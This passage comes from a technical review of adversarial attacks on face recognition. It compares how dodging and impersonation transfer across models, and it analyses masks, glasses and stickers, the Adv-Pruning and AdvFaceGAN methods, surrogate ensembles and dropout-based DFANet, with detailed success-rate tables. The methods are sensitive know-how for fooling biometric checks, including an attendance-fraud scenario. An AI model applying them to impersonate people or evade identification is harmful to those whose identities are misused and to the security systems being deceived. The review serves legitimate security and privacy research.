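| Khedr and colleagues | ArcFace | FaceNet | 8 / 8 | FAR 0.001 | 48.2 | 29.3 |
| Khedr and colleagues | ArcFace | MobileFace | 8 / 8 | FAR 0.001 | 75.8 | 65.8 |
| Khedr and colleagues | ArcFace | IR50-CosFace | 8 / 8 | FAR 0.001 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
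| Khedr and colleagues | FaceNet | ArcFace | 8 / 8 | FAR 0.001 | 51.1 | 13.4 |
| Khedr and colleagues | FaceNet | ResNet-101 | 8 / 8 | FAR 0.001 | 28.0 | 12.4 |
| Khedr and colleagues | FaceNet | IR50-CosFace | 8 / 8 | FAR 0.001 | 42.2 | 29.9 |
| *FACESEC* | four other designs | VGGFace | 8 / 8 | none (fixed list) | 40 | 11 |
| *FACESEC* | four other designs | FaceNet | 8 / 8 | none (fixed list) | 83 | 23 |
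| *FACESEC* | four other designs | ArcFace50 | 8 / 8 | none (fixed list) | 87 | 13 |

### Dodging led with half the budget

The two rates in the experiment by Byun and colleagues cannot be compared directly because the goals had unequal budgets. Impersonation had the larger budget, yet dodging had the higher rate for all five attacks on all three verifiers, by between 13 and 40 points. With equal budgets, its lead would almost certainly have been larger, though by an unknown amount. An unusually strict threshold could account for some of the lead.

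Compared with the best earlier attack, the pillow method raised the average impersonation rate from 61.4% to 73.4% and the average dodging rate from 86.7% to 93.9%. Impersonation gained more percentage points, but dodging had little room left to improve. The method eliminated 54% of the remaining dodging failures and 31% of the remaining impersonation failures.

### Why a fixed list of people widens the gap

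The largest gaps in the table come from *FACESEC*, partly because of the task. With 100 people on the list, 99 answers count as a successful dodge and only one as a successful impersonation. An alteration that made the network answer at random would therefore dodge 99% of the time and impersonate 1% of the time. The transferred impersonation rates of 11% to 23% are low but far above chance, so the surrogates must have helped steer the alterations towards the chosen person.

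When a system picks from a fixed list of people, an impersonation succeeds only if the image matches the target better than anyone else on the list, including the source person. A verifier doesn't require this, so figures from fixed-list systems probably overstate how badly impersonation transfers to a verifier.

Still, the *FACESEC* results separate the difficulty of a goal from the difficulty of transferring it. When the attacker knew everything about the network, impersonation succeeded for 87% to 100% of images and dodging for 94% to 100%. The large gap opened only when the attacker had to work from surrogates. (Success rates near 100% can hide differences in how large a change each goal needs.)

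In the white-box test on VGGFace, the impersonation attack was, oddly, better at dodging than the attack designed for it. The impersonation attack succeeded on all 100 images, and each success was also a dodge because the network no longer named the right person. The dodging attack, which pushes an image away from its correct label, succeeded on only 94.

### A better surrogate helps impersonation more

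Khedr and colleagues used two surrogates against largely the same verifiers, so their results can test the argument that wrong guidance from the surrogate hurts impersonation more than dodging. Across the eight verifiers in both sets of results, the momentum attack with FaceNet as the surrogate succeeded at dodging 49.5% of the time on average and at impersonation 26.7% of the time. With ArcFace as the surrogate, the averages were 65.0% and 53.5%. ArcFace, the better surrogate, doubled the impersonation rate but raised the dodging rate by less than a third.

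Each verifier's threshold stayed the same, so it can't explain the change. A ceiling effect doesn't explain it either, since all four averages are well below 100%. The change is the clearest support in these experiments for the idea that impersonation depends more on accurate guidance.

The gap almost vanished on IR50-CosFace, where ArcFace gave 69.8% for dodging and 69.7% for impersonation. Khedr and colleagues attribute the strong transfer between these two models to their shared backbone, the main part of the network. The closer a surrogate is to the verifier, the more the attack resembles a white-box one, and under Yang and colleagues' lenient thresholds, white-box impersonation usually needed a smaller change than dodging. Similarly, in *FACESEC*, both goals succeeded on every image once the attacker knew FaceNet's design, though not its training photographs.

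In Khedr and colleagues' results, dodging succeeded more often than impersonation in 214 of the 216 combinations of attack, surrogate and verifier. The two exceptions were also on IR50-CosFace, where two versions of SAA-StarGAN, each changing two attributes, had slightly higher rates for impersonation than for dodging (73.0% to 72.1% and 76.6% to 75.6%). The experiment used 5,000 source people, and with that many pairs a difference of one point is about one standard error, so both exceptions could be chance.

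IR50-CosFace also gives the paper's headline impersonation rate of 80.5%, the best result on any single unseen verifier. With ArcFace as the surrogate, SAA-StarGAN averaged 58.4% across the nine verifiers, compared with 50.8% for the momentum attack.

### Masks, glasses and stickers

The gap between dodging and impersonation is widest in relative terms when the attacker can only alter a small area or an accessory. *FACESEC* digitally simulates patterned face masks, eyeglass frames and stickers. When the attacker knew nothing about the system, the masks achieved dodging 26% to 30% of the time but impersonation at most 1% of the time. Impersonation stayed at or below 1% even when the attacker had the training photographs. Knowing the network's design raised it to 26% on FaceNet, but to no more than 4% on the other four networks. With full knowledge of the system, the attacker achieved impersonation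 60% to 100% of the time with the same kind of mask, so almost all of the mask's impersonation effect was specific to the network it was computed on.

Glasses followed the same pattern, with transfer rates of 3% to 23% for dodging and 0% to 2% for impersonation. Stickers on the cheeks and forehead barely transferred for either goal, reaching at most 5% for dodging and 1% for impersonation.

*FACESEC* also covers verifiers, with thresholds set at a FAR of 0.001. In most cases, black-box impersonation with accessories succeeded less than 10% of the time against them. Dodging with glasses or stickers typically succeeded about 20% of the time with a single surrogate. When the researchers combined surrogates, the dodging rate with glasses rose to 54% on FaceNet and 79% on VGGFace.

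Khedr and colleagues tested the same mask attack on their own verifiers. With ArcFace as the surrogate, it succeeded at dodging 62.6% of the time on average, about as often as the momentum attack. It succeeded at impersonation only 16.3% of the time, a third as often as the momentum attack.

A likely reason is that a mask hides the mouth and part of the nose, whatever its pattern. This removes information about the source person, which helps with dodging, but adds nothing that resembles the chosen identity. Testing a plain mask of the same shape would check this explanation and provide the clean success rate for this attack. Neither paper's transfer tables include this test, so it's unclear how much of the dodging rate comes from the computed pattern.

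The sticker results raise a similar doubt about impersonation. Stickers computed on FaceNet achieved impersonation in 7.4% to 11.5% of pairs across the nine verifiers that Khedr and colleagues tested. Because these rates are low and similar across verifiers, they could include some pairs that would have matched without a sticker, as on CelebA-HQ. If the thresholds worked as intended, only about 0.1% of unaltered pairs would match, but the tables don't include results for unaltered photographs that could confirm this.

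An attacker might also want one pattern that works for many people. In *FACESEC*, a single mask pattern shared by 20 faces dodged recognition 56% to 91% of the time on known fixed-list systems. *FACESEC* did not test shared patterns for impersonation and describes finding an effective one as an open problem.

### Dodging can transfer poorly too

Dodging can transfer more often than impersonation and still fail most of the time. In Khedr and colleagues' experiments, the momentum attack dodged only 28.0% of the time when transferred from FaceNet to ResNet-101. On VGGFace with a fixed list of people, the best single surrogate in *FACESEC* produced a dodge for 16% of images, or 8% without momentum, even though it was trained on the same photographs as its target. Combining four surrogates helped considerably, but small changes across the whole image still dodged the VGGFace verifier only 26%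 of the time.

Some photographs may be especially resistant to transfer. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, mainly study impersonation, generating new faces that a system mistakes for a chosen person. They noticed that some face images consistently failed to transfer, both with their method and with a conventional iterative attack.

Verification tests use different image pairs for dodging and impersonation. Unless researchers alter the same source photographs for both goals, one set may contain more images that are hard to attack, which would skew the comparison. Reporting results for each source photograph, as well as the average, would reveal this.

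### How much depends on the protocol

Two of the groups tested transfer from ArcFace to FaceNet, so their results can be compared. The weakest attack that Byun and colleagues tried dodged 90.8% of the time, while the momentum attack dodged 48.2% of the time for Khedr and colleagues. Both groups report a budget of 8 for dodging. Their dodging rates differ by almost 43 points, which is more than the gap between dodging and impersonation in either paper (about 26 and 19 points for these attacks).

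Several differences in method could explain it. Byun and colleagues ran 300 steps instead of 40 and randomly resized the image during the attack. They may also have used other copies of the models and other thresholds. Khedr and colleagues scored dodging against the original photograph, which would lower their dodging rate and understate dodging's lead at a real border gate, but their strict thresholds make that lead look larger.

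Their budget is also hard to reconcile with their measurements of image quality. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a maximum change of 8 units out of 255 can't produce a mean squared error above 0.001, but they report 0.029 for the momentum attack computed on ArcFace. They may have measured the error on another scale or after resizing, or the images may have changed by more than the stated budget.

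More recent work has done little to settle these questions. Few papers from 2025 and 2026 seem to report transfer rates for both goals under one protocol, perhaps because the goals now serve different purposes.

These figures support the common claim for small changes across the whole image when the surrogate and the verifier differ substantially, and most strongly for masks and glasses. The support weakens as the surrogate becomes more like the verifier. None of the four groups reports transfer rates for the same altered images at several thresholds. Doing so would require no new attacks, because an experimenter could save the similarity scores and recount the successes at a FAR of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, with the clean success rate beside each. The recount would show how much of dodging's lead comes from the operator's choice of threshold.

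## Whether impersonating one person also hides another

An object classifier gives each image one label. If an attacker makes it label a photograph of a dog "teapot", the label is no longer "dog", so every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one.

A verifier, by contrast, compares each pair of photographs independently, so an altered photograph can match both the chosen identity and the source person. Zhou and Ling (2024) call such photographs multi-identity samples in *PPR*, an early version of Zhou and colleagues' *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks*. They also found some among unaltered LFW photographs, usually of people who look alike.

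### Room for two people

Suppose the photographs of two strangers have a cosine similarity of 0.05, so their embeddings are about 87 degrees apart. With a threshold of 0.3, each person's region extends 72.5 degrees in every direction, so the two regions overlap widely.

As the embedding of the source photograph rotates straight towards the chosen identity, it enters that identity's region after 14.6 degrees but leaves the source person's region only after 72.5 degrees.

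| Turn (degrees) | Score against source photograph | Score against chosen identity | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | source person |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.22 | source person |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.54 | both |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.89 | both |
| 80 | 0.17 | 0.99 | chosen identity |

For two embeddings with cosine $c$, the point halfway between them has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with each. Here that is 0.72, which is higher than the 0.65 assumed earlier for two ordinary photographs of one person. To rule out double matches, an operator would need a threshold above 0.72, and the verifier would then reject most genuine pairs. A threshold of 0.5 narrows the overlap, but double matches still occur from 27 to 60 degrees.

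The table compares the altered image with the photograph it was made from. A different photograph of the source person is already about 49 degrees from the original before any alteration, so the altered image usually stops matching that photograph sooner than it stops matching the original.

### What impersonation images did on unseen models

Zhou and Ling measured how often this happens. They altered LFW photographs using MobileFace as the surrogate and only the impersonation loss, with a budget of 10 and up to 200 steps. They set every threshold at a FAR of 0.001. Their baseline attack, diverse inputs, randomly transforms the image at each step so that the alteration depends less on exact pixel positions.

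On the two unseen models, the images matched the chosen identity in 18.4% of cases for IR152, a deep residual network, and 32.9% for FaceNet. They hid the source person in only 2.2% of cases on IR152 and 18.2% on FaceNet, compared with 99.2% on MobileFace itself.

Zhou and Ling also report what share of the successful impersonations still matched the source person: 95.6% on IR152, 75.7% on FaceNet and 0.8% on MobileFace. Combining these figures gives the full breakdown, in per cent of all images:

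| Model | Chosen identity only | Both people | Source person only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace (surrogate) | 99.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FaceNet (unseen) | 8.0 | 24.9 | 56.9 | 10.2 |
| IR152 (unseen) | 0.8 | 17.6 | 80.2 | 1.4 |

Geometry explains most of this. On the surrogate, the attack can turn the embedding far enough that it stops matching the source person and matches the chosen identity. On an unseen model, the same image turns the embedding less, so it often stops matching the source without matching the chosen identity. On FaceNet, more than half of the images that hid the source person matched neither person.

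The 2.2% and 18.2% are dodging rates for images made to impersonate, so they don't show that dodging transfers badly. Attacks designed for dodging do much better. Zhou and Ling also scored each image against the photograph they had altered to make it, which makes dodging harder.

Six other attacks computed on MobileFace showed the same pattern as diverse inputs. Between 83.9% and 98.6% of their successful impersonations on the unseen models still matched the source person.

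*AdvFaceGAN* (Huang et al., 2025) found the same thing with other models and the momentum attack, using 10 source faces and 100 chosen faces from LFW. The attack always achieved impersonation on the three models whose internals it could use, and the image matched both people in 6.3% of cases on ArcFace, 1.9% on FaceNet and 37.8% on ResNet50. On three unseen models, at least 98% of the successful impersonations also matched the source person.

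In their tests, images made with the momentum attack on ArcFace scored an average of 0.44 against the source and 0.40 against the chosen identity when tested on MobileFace. Both averages are well above the threshold of 0.211, so the typical image matched both people. If the two people's embeddings are roughly at right angles, scores like these also mean that about two thirds of the altered embedding's squared length points towards neither of them, so much of the change computed on ArcFace moved the embedding in other directions.

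Those thresholds are more lenient than the paper suggests. Huang and colleagues describe them as set at a FAR of 0.1%, but they are the values chosen in RobFR for accuracy on LFW. When the paper checked the thresholds on a different dataset, they accepted 0.4% of strangers on MobileFace, 1.7% on CosFace and 1.9% on SphereFace. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) reports the same problem in privacy research, where thresholds inherited from earlier work accepted 2.4% to 3.8% of strangers instead of the nominal 1%. Correcting them moved the dodging and impersonation results in opposite directions. A lenient threshold enlarges both people's regions and so inflates the count of double matches, but it can't explain all of them, since Zhou and Ling found the same pattern at a FAR of 0.001.

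### Asking for both at once

An attacker who wants to match the chosen identity and also hide the source person can add the two losses together. Let $e$ be the altered photograph's embedding, $s$ the source photograph's and $t$ the chosen identity's, all of length one. Zhou and Ling's combined loss is then

$$\lambda\lVert e-t\rVert^2-\lVert e-s\rVert^2=\text{constant}-2\,e\cdot(\lambda t-s)$$

Minimising it pulls $e$ towards $\lambda t-s$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. If the attacker could place the embedding anywhere, the goals would barely conflict. For the strangers above and $\lambda=5$, the best embedding scores 0.98 against the chosen identity and −0.15 against the source.

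But the attacker controls pixels, and can change each colour value by at most 10 units. Raising some values helps impersonation while lowering them helps dodging, so the attacker has to choose one direction. An impersonation may only just succeed on an unseen model, so using some of the allowed change for dodging can make it fail. Zhou and Ling plot this trade-off and show that the impersonation rate falls as the weight shifts towards dodging.

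Adding the second loss with a small weight did not reduce average impersonation, though. In the paper's main comparison, the combined loss raised the dodging rate from 2.2% to 3.9% on IR152 and from 18.2% to 26.5% on FaceNet, while average impersonation went from 25.6% to 26.0%. But continuing the attack on those finished images with more weight on dodging lowered the dodging rate on FaceNet to 23.2%, because the new changes disrupted the old ones.

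Their remedy, which the later version of the paper calls Adv-Pruning, keeps the two sets of changes apart. It has three stages:

1. Priming runs the combined attack with most of the weight on impersonation.
2. Pruning ranks the changes to the colour values by size and resets the smallest ones to zero. In one test it reset 20% of them.
3. Restoration runs the attack again with more weight on dodging, but may alter only the values that pruning has reset.

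The method assumes that small changes contribute little to impersonation. Zhou and Ling support this by treating the network as linear, so that the size of a change sets an upper limit on how far it can move the output. But a small change in a sensitive place could still matter more than a large one elsewhere. Their experiment is more convincing. Resetting the smallest 20% of changes lowered average impersonation from 26.0% to 25.4%, while resetting a random 20% lowered it to 15.1%.

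With all three stages, the dodging rate was 7.3% on IR152 and 36.4% on FaceNet, and the impersonation rate was 26.6%. Dodging doubled on FaceNet and more than tripled on IR152 compared with the original attack, but IR152 still matched nearly 93% of the images to the source person. Adding pruning and restoration to a stronger method for combining the losses gave the best results in this comparison, with dodging at 17.5% on IR152 and 44.9% on FaceNet, and impersonation at 37.8%.

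Some of the gain may be noise. The later version repeats the test with cosine similarity in place of squared distance. For embeddings of length one, the two losses differ only by a constant and a factor of two, so with the same weights the attack should be identical. Yet the dodging rate on FaceNet was 39.7%, compared with 36.4% in the first comparison and 35.5% in another test. Random transformations or retuned weights could explain this spread of about four points. The ten-point gain over the combined loss is larger than the spread, but the gain of three or four points on IR152 is harder to judge.

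### Keeping the resemblance on purpose

AdvFaceGAN aims for the double match that Adv-Pruning tries to remove. Huang and colleagues imagine a dishonest employee who submits an altered photograph to a company's attendance system. An administrator looks at it, and the system checks it against the employee's existing photographs. If it passes and also matches an outsider, the outsider can clock in as the employee, who can go on using the system normally. (The paper is inconsistent about whose photograph is altered. The scheme only makes sense if it is the employee's, because the administrator would notice a stranger.)

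The method trains an image generator that takes one photograph of each person and produces a faint pattern to add to the source photograph. A second network learns to tell altered faces from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. Other terms in the training loss penalise changes that exceed a size limit or disturb the structure of the image. The identity term combines similarity to both people, measured on several surrogates:

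$$L_{\text{identity}}=L_{\text{chosen}}+\eta\,L_{\text{source}}$$

Each part of the loss shrinks as the altered face becomes more similar to the person that part refers to. The weight $\eta$ was 0.15. The source person's part has the opposite sign from the one in Zhou and Ling's combined loss.

In a test on FaceNet, adding the source term lowered the impersonation rate slightly, from 79.2% to 75.5%, and raised the share of images that matched both people from 30.4% to 42.3%. Average similarity to the chosen identity fell from 0.56 to 0.53, while similarity to the source rose from 0.39 to 0.48. As Huang and colleagues relaxed the limit on the size of the changes, impersonation improved and then levelled off, but double matches rose and then fell because larger changes began to push the image out of the source person's region.

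The table gives results on unseen open models, in per cent. The first figure in each cell is the share of images that matched the chosen identity, and the second is the share that matched both people. The "basic" version leaves out the source and structure terms.

| Method | MobileFace | SphereFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | 97.6 / 96.6 | 86.0 / 84.5 | 80.2 / 78.9 |
| AdvFaceGAN, basic | 99.3 / 79.0 | 87.2 / 82.3 | 96.8 / 92.0 |
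| AdvFaceGAN, full | 99.2 / 96.0 | 83.5 / 81.8 | 94.4 / 93.9 |

Huang and colleagues claim that AdvFaceGAN transfers best for double matches, but the ordinary momentum attack did slightly better on two of the three models without trying to preserve the source person. The extra terms helped a lot on MobileFace and hardly at all on the other two. AdvFaceGAN has a clearer advantage on the models it was trained with, where the momentum attack usually destroyed the resemblance to the source. Its changes are also less visible. Huang and colleagues also report more double matches than rival methods on commercial services.

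As in Zhou and Ling's tests, the source score seems to compare each image with the same photograph that was altered to make it. Images from one attack that makes very small changes averaged 0.97 against the source, which is too high for two separate photographs. The attendance system in the scenario would compare the image with the employee's other photographs, which makes a double match harder, so the table probably overstates how well every method would do there.

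### Which result counts as success

A face login compares the new image only with the enrolled person's, so the ordinary impersonation rate is the right measure, even if the image also resembles the person holding the device. That rate is not enough if the operator keeps the image, because an investigator could later use it to search for the source person. Zhou and Ling have this case in mind when they argue that criminals need to impersonate someone else and avoid being recognized as themselves at the same time.

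A watchlist search is different if it raises an alarm for every listed person whose score passes the threshold. Someone on the list then has to avoid matching their own entry, and resembling a stranger as well doesn't help. On FaceNet, Zhou and Ling's baseline images would avoid that match 18.2% of the time, although their impersonation rate was 32.9%.

Some systems return only the closest match. *Flux-Guard* (2026), a privacy tool, suits these systems because it tries to bring a photograph closer to a target person than to the source person. In the example of the two strangers, the embedding meets this goal after moving about 44 degrees, well before it leaves the source person's region at 72.5 degrees. This hides the source person only if the database being searched contains the target or somebody else who scores higher than the source person. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*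 (2025) adds that a searcher who looks at the top two matches may still find the source person.

This is a problem for privacy tools that researchers test by impersonation. *Machine Pareidolia* (2026), which protects photographs by changing the facial expression, reports its impersonation results as a "Protection Success Rate". If that rate counts matches to the target, its successes include photographs that still match their owners. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) reports that earlier impersonation-based tools gave only weak protection when judged by dodging, and argues that privacy tools should put dodging first. The dodging rate is the relevant measure for someone who wants to avoid being found.

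When a human guard also checks the photograph, it has to look like the person it is supposed to show. It still doesn't need a double match from the software unless the system also compares it with that person's other photographs, as in the attendance example. In that case, both the guard and the software have to accept the photograph, so Huang and colleagues' stricter count is the appropriate one. They suggest that employers take registration photographs live instead of accepting uploaded files, which would prevent people from submitting altered ones.

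## Surrogate ensembles and dropout inside the surrogate

Momentum only partly keeps an altered image from relying on the surrogate's quirks. A stronger remedy is to vary the surrogate while the attack runs, so that only changes that work on many versions of it survive. For impersonation, the objective becomes

$$\min_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{F}\bigl[D_F(x',x^r)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

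where $F$ is drawn from a family of models and $D_F$ is the squared distance between the two embeddings under model $F$. Dodging maximises the same average. The methods differ mainly in where the family comes from. It can consist of separately trained networks, one network with random parts switched off, or snapshots of a network during training.

A simplified calculation shows why averaging might help. Suppose each surrogate's gradient has a part that all face models share and a part peculiar to that surrogate, and that the peculiar parts point in unrelated directions. If one surrogate's gradient has a cosine of $\rho$ with the shared direction, the average over $K$ surrogates has a cosine of

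$$\rho_K=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho^2+(1-\rho^2)/K}}$$

With $\rho=0.3$, four surrogates give 0.53 and 17 give 0.79. Real quirks won't be this independent, because variants of one network share many of them, and averaging over the variants does not remove the shared ones.

If a wrong direction reduces the success of impersonation more than that of dodging, as the earlier geometric argument suggests, surrogate ensembles and dropout should help impersonation more. Few experiments test this, because most papers on the subject measure only impersonation.

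### Distances instead of labels

The choice of loss already removes one source of quirks, because a feature-level loss doesn't refer to the people in the surrogate's training set.

Zhong and Deng ran their comparison of the two kinds of loss on four copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network. They trained each copy on a different photograph collection:

- CASIA-WebFace ("WebFace"), with 490,000 images of 10,575 celebrities
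- IMDb-Face, with 1.7 million images of 59,000 people
- VGGFace2, with 3.31 million images of 9,131 people
- MS-Celeb-1M ("MS1M"), a collection with more than a million images

Each copy served as the surrogate against the other three, for twelve pairings. Under the plain iterative attack, impersonation succeeded on average 11.2% of the time with the label-based loss and 27.8% with the feature-level loss. With VGGFace2 as the surrogate and WebFace as the target, switching to the feature-level loss raised the rate from 31.9% to 66.0%.

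Individual pairings varied widely around the average. With the feature-level loss, VGGFace2 to WebFace was the best pairing, while WebFace to MS1M reached only 4.95%. The network trained on WebFace, the smallest collection, was both the worst surrogate and the easiest target. Among the three collections with stated sizes, networks trained on more images were better surrogates, but three networks are too few to establish a rule.

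### Several networks, or several versions of the image

In an ensemble attack, the attacker computes a gradient on each of $K$ surrogates and adds them up:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\sum_k w_k\nabla_x D_k(x_t,x^r)}{\bigl\lVert\sum_k w_k\nabla_x D_k(x_t,x^r)\bigr\rVert}$$

The weights $w_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. Everything else works as in the momentum attack, and the attacker still produces a single image.

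*Sibling-Attack* includes a small test of which networks are worth combining. It computes adversarial images for 1,000 LFW pairs on one or two of three surrogates and reports their impersonation rates on two unseen residual networks. The budget was 40 on the scale of 0 to 255, four times the usual 10.

| Surrogates | IR50 (%) | ResNet-101 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| IRSE50 | 63.4 | 76.8 |
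| FaceNet | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| IR152 and FaceNet | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| IRSE50 and FaceNet | 65.8 | 77.9 |
| IR152 and IRSE50 | 89.3 | 89.7 |

Combining IR152 with IRSE50, another residual network, raised both rates by more than ten points. Adding FaceNet to either of them changed little, even though FaceNet differs most from the other two. Images computed on FaceNet alone hardly ever fooled these two targets, so its gradient contained little of the shared part. A useful partner has to differ from the first surrogate and also transfer reasonably well by itself.

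Input diversity needs only one network. The attacker randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before computing each gradient. Each transformation makes the network act like a slightly different one, so this method also averages over a family of networks. In Zhong and Deng's twelve pairings, adding such transformations to the momentum attack raised the average impersonation rate from 39.1% to 78.7%. Adding random noise to the image made little difference.

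The pillow method of Byun and colleagues is an elaborate form of input diversity. Which goal it helped more depended on the measure.

### How dropout changes the surrogate

Transforming images varies only the network's input. Zhong and Deng wanted to vary the network itself without training new ones. Their method, DFANet (dropout face attacking network), uses dropout, which normally means randomly switching off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. DFANet switches parts off after training, while the attacker is computing the alteration.

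At every step of the attack, DFANet does the following:

1. It draws a fresh random mask of zeros and ones for the output of each convolutional layer. (These layers detect local patterns in the image.)
2. It passes the altered image and the reference photograph through the network, multiplying each layer's output by that layer's mask.
3. It computes the distance between the two embeddings and traces the gradient back to the pixels using the same masks.
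4. It takes one step of the usual attack and discards the masks.

For the output $o_i$ of layer $i$ at step $t$, the masking is

$$\tilde o_i^{\,t}=M_i^{\,t}\odot o_i^{\,t}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. Each entry of the mask $M_i^{\,t}$ is zero with probability $p$, the drop rate. Keeping the same masks for the backward pass matters because the gradient then belongs to the thinned network that produced the embeddings.

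The drop rate has to suit the network. Too little dropout leaves the thinned networks nearly identical, so their gradients add no variety, while too much leaves them unable to recognise faces, so their gradients are useless. Success rates therefore rose and then fell as Zhong and Deng increased the drop rate. They settled on 0.1 for ResNet-50 and for SENet-50, a similar network that also learns how much weight to give each of its feature channels. Inception-ResNet worked best at about 0.05 and the small MobileNet at about 0.025. These low rates are enough because every convolutional layer loses part of its output, and the damage accumulates.

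DFANet also needs many steps. Each step samples only one thinned network, which probably gives a worse update than the intact network would. When Zhong and Deng added dropout to an attack with momentum and diverse inputs, the success rate was lower at first and exceeded that of the version without dropout only as the number of steps grew. They ran DFANet for 1,500 steps, compared with about 13 for the plain attack. Running the plain or momentum attack for longer made almost no difference, since every step used the same network on nearly the same image.

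Momentum makes the averaging explicit by keeping a running total of the gradients. Zhong and Deng set its decay factor $\mu$ to 1, so earlier gradients keep their full weight. After 1,500 steps, the total is the sum of gradients from 1,500 differently thinned networks, which may be why dropout and momentum work so well together. Across the twelve pairings, dropout alone reached 63.5%, momentum alone 39.1%, and the two together 85.2%.

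The best evidence for the overfitting explanation comes from Zhong and Deng, who tracked the distances of 100 pairs on the surrogate and three unseen models throughout the attack. In the plain attack, the distance to the chosen identity fell steadily on the surrogate but stayed much larger on the unseen models. Dropout made the surrogate's distance fluctuate and end up higher, while the distances on the unseen models ended up lower. Combining dropout with momentum and diverse inputs made the attack less successful on the surrogate and more successful on the unseen models, so that the distances were almost the same.

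### How far impersonation rates rose

For their main test, Zhong and Deng paired each of 100 source photographs with each of 100 photographs of chosen identities. None of the 10,000 pairs matched before the attack. The perturbation budget was 10, and each threshold was set to give a FAR of 0.001. Transfer was weakest from WebFace to MS1M, where the success rate rose from 4.95% with the plain attack to 25.82% with dropout and 64.00% with dropout, momentum and diverse inputs. Transfer was strongest from VGGFace2 to WebFace, where the same three attacks had success rates of 65.95%, 91.91% and 96.76%.

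Dropout accounts for only part of the final figures. Momentum and diverse inputs without dropout reached 50.22% and 91.86% on those two pairings, so dropout added about 14 points to the first and 5 to the second.

Zhong and Deng ran the same comparison with networks that differed in training loss and with networks that differed in architecture. Each figure below is the average impersonation rate, in per cent, over twelve pairings.

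| What differs | Plain | Dropout | Momentum and diverse inputs | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 27.8 | 63.5 | 78.7 | 88.3 |
| Loss function | 24.2 | 64.4 | 85.6 | 90.7 |
| Architecture | 18.9 | 48.1 | 81.9 | 88.5 |

Impersonation usually transfers to these networks once the attacker varies the surrogate enough, with success rates averaging near 90%. The thresholds were fairly strict, and no pair counted as a success without the attack. The common claim that impersonation transfers poorly fits the plain attack's 19% to 28% much better, but an attacker has no reason to stop at the plain attack.

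The weaker claim, that dodging transfers better than impersonation, could still be true. To test dodging, Zhong and Deng altered half of the photographs in two other face collections and plotted how much worse nine unseen models then performed. DFANet lowered performance more than the plain attack did, so dropout helps dodging as well. The plots don't give the rates needed to tell whether it helps dodging more than impersonation.

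In each row of the table, the networks differ in only one respect. All the networks in the first two rows are ResNet-50s, and all those in the architecture test were trained on WebFace with the same loss. Zhong and Deng trained all the networks themselves, so they probably cropped and aligned the faces the same way for each. A real unseen verifier may differ from the surrogate in all these respects at once.

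Architecture affects the impersonation rate even when the training data is held constant. Each cell below gives the impersonation rates, in per cent, for the plain attack, dropout alone and all three methods together.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | SENet-50 | MobileNet | Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 39.9 / 90.8 / 99.7 | 13.5 / 67.5 / 92.8 | 11.6 / 54.2 / 87.6 |
| SENet-50 | 52.1 / 88.6 / 99.5 | – | 18.5 / 49.6 / 94.2 | 15.3 / 36.6 / 88.4 |
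| MobileNet | 12.9 / 36.3 / 92.1 | 12.8 / 36.4 / 92.0 | – | 4.2 / 11.7 / 64.8 |
| Inception-ResNet | 18.5 / 41.5 / 89.0 | 17.8 / 40.7 / 88.6 | 9.3 / 23.6 / 73.4 | – |

With dropout alone, attacks between ResNet-50 and SENet-50, which have the same basic building blocks, succeeded about 90% of the time. For the other ten pairings, the success rate ranged from 12% to 68%. Even the full combination fooled the unseen network in fewer than two thirds of attempts when images made on MobileNet were tested on Inception-ResNet.

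Zhong and Deng also used their attacks to build TALFW, an altered version of LFW for testing other systems. Dropout added two to five points to an ensemble attack on Face++, a commercial service.

### Lower rates between less similar models

Later experiments tried the same methods on FaceNet, MobileFace, IRSE50 and IR152, four public models that have less in common. Dropout did much worse on these models. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Diverse Parameters*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024) computed impersonations on IRSE50 with dropout and tested them on FaceNet, where they succeeded 26.7% of the time on LFW and 25.5% on CelebA-HQ. These rates are fairly compared with those for dropout alone in Zhong and Deng's tests, which averaged 48% across architectures and 64% across training data.

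The number of steps doesn't seem to explain the difference, although that experiment used only 200, which could have been too few for dropout. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Beneficial Perturbation*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2022) ran dropout for 1,500 steps with the same budget and FAR, and got 20.9% on LFW for the same surrogate and target.

They also tested dropout, momentum and diverse inputs together. Across the twelve pairings of the four public models, impersonation on LFW succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 88% to 91% in Zhong and Deng's three tests. Images made on MobileFace fooled IRSE50 about 99% of the time, and so did images made on IRSE50 against MobileFace. Without those two pairings, the average was 43%.

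The photographs also differed between the two sets of experiments, and details such as the drop rate may have differed too. But the budget, steps, FAR and attack were nominally the same, so the most likely reason for a fall of more than 35 points is that the public models are less similar to one another. If so, Zhong and Deng's figures show what is possible when the attacker can train a model very similar to the target, and they overstate what to expect against a model of unknown origin.

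Diverse inputs improved transfer more than dropout did on the public models. Used without momentum, they beat dropout in 11 of the 12 pairings on LFW in both the 2022 and 2024 papers. The two papers share a first author and use the same models, so their agreement isn't independent. Adding dropout to momentum and diverse inputs raised the average from 49% to 52%. So the random transformations, which Zhong and Deng treated as part of their baseline, account for more of the transfer than dropout, the method their paper is named after.

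### Making the surrogate resist the attack

Dropout damages the surrogate at random, but Zhou, Ling and colleagues wanted to change it in the direction that hinders the attacker most. Engineers often add difficult examples when they train a network so that it generalizes better. In an attack, the network is fixed and the image changes, so the counterpart of a difficult example is a difficult model, one on which the current altered image does badly.

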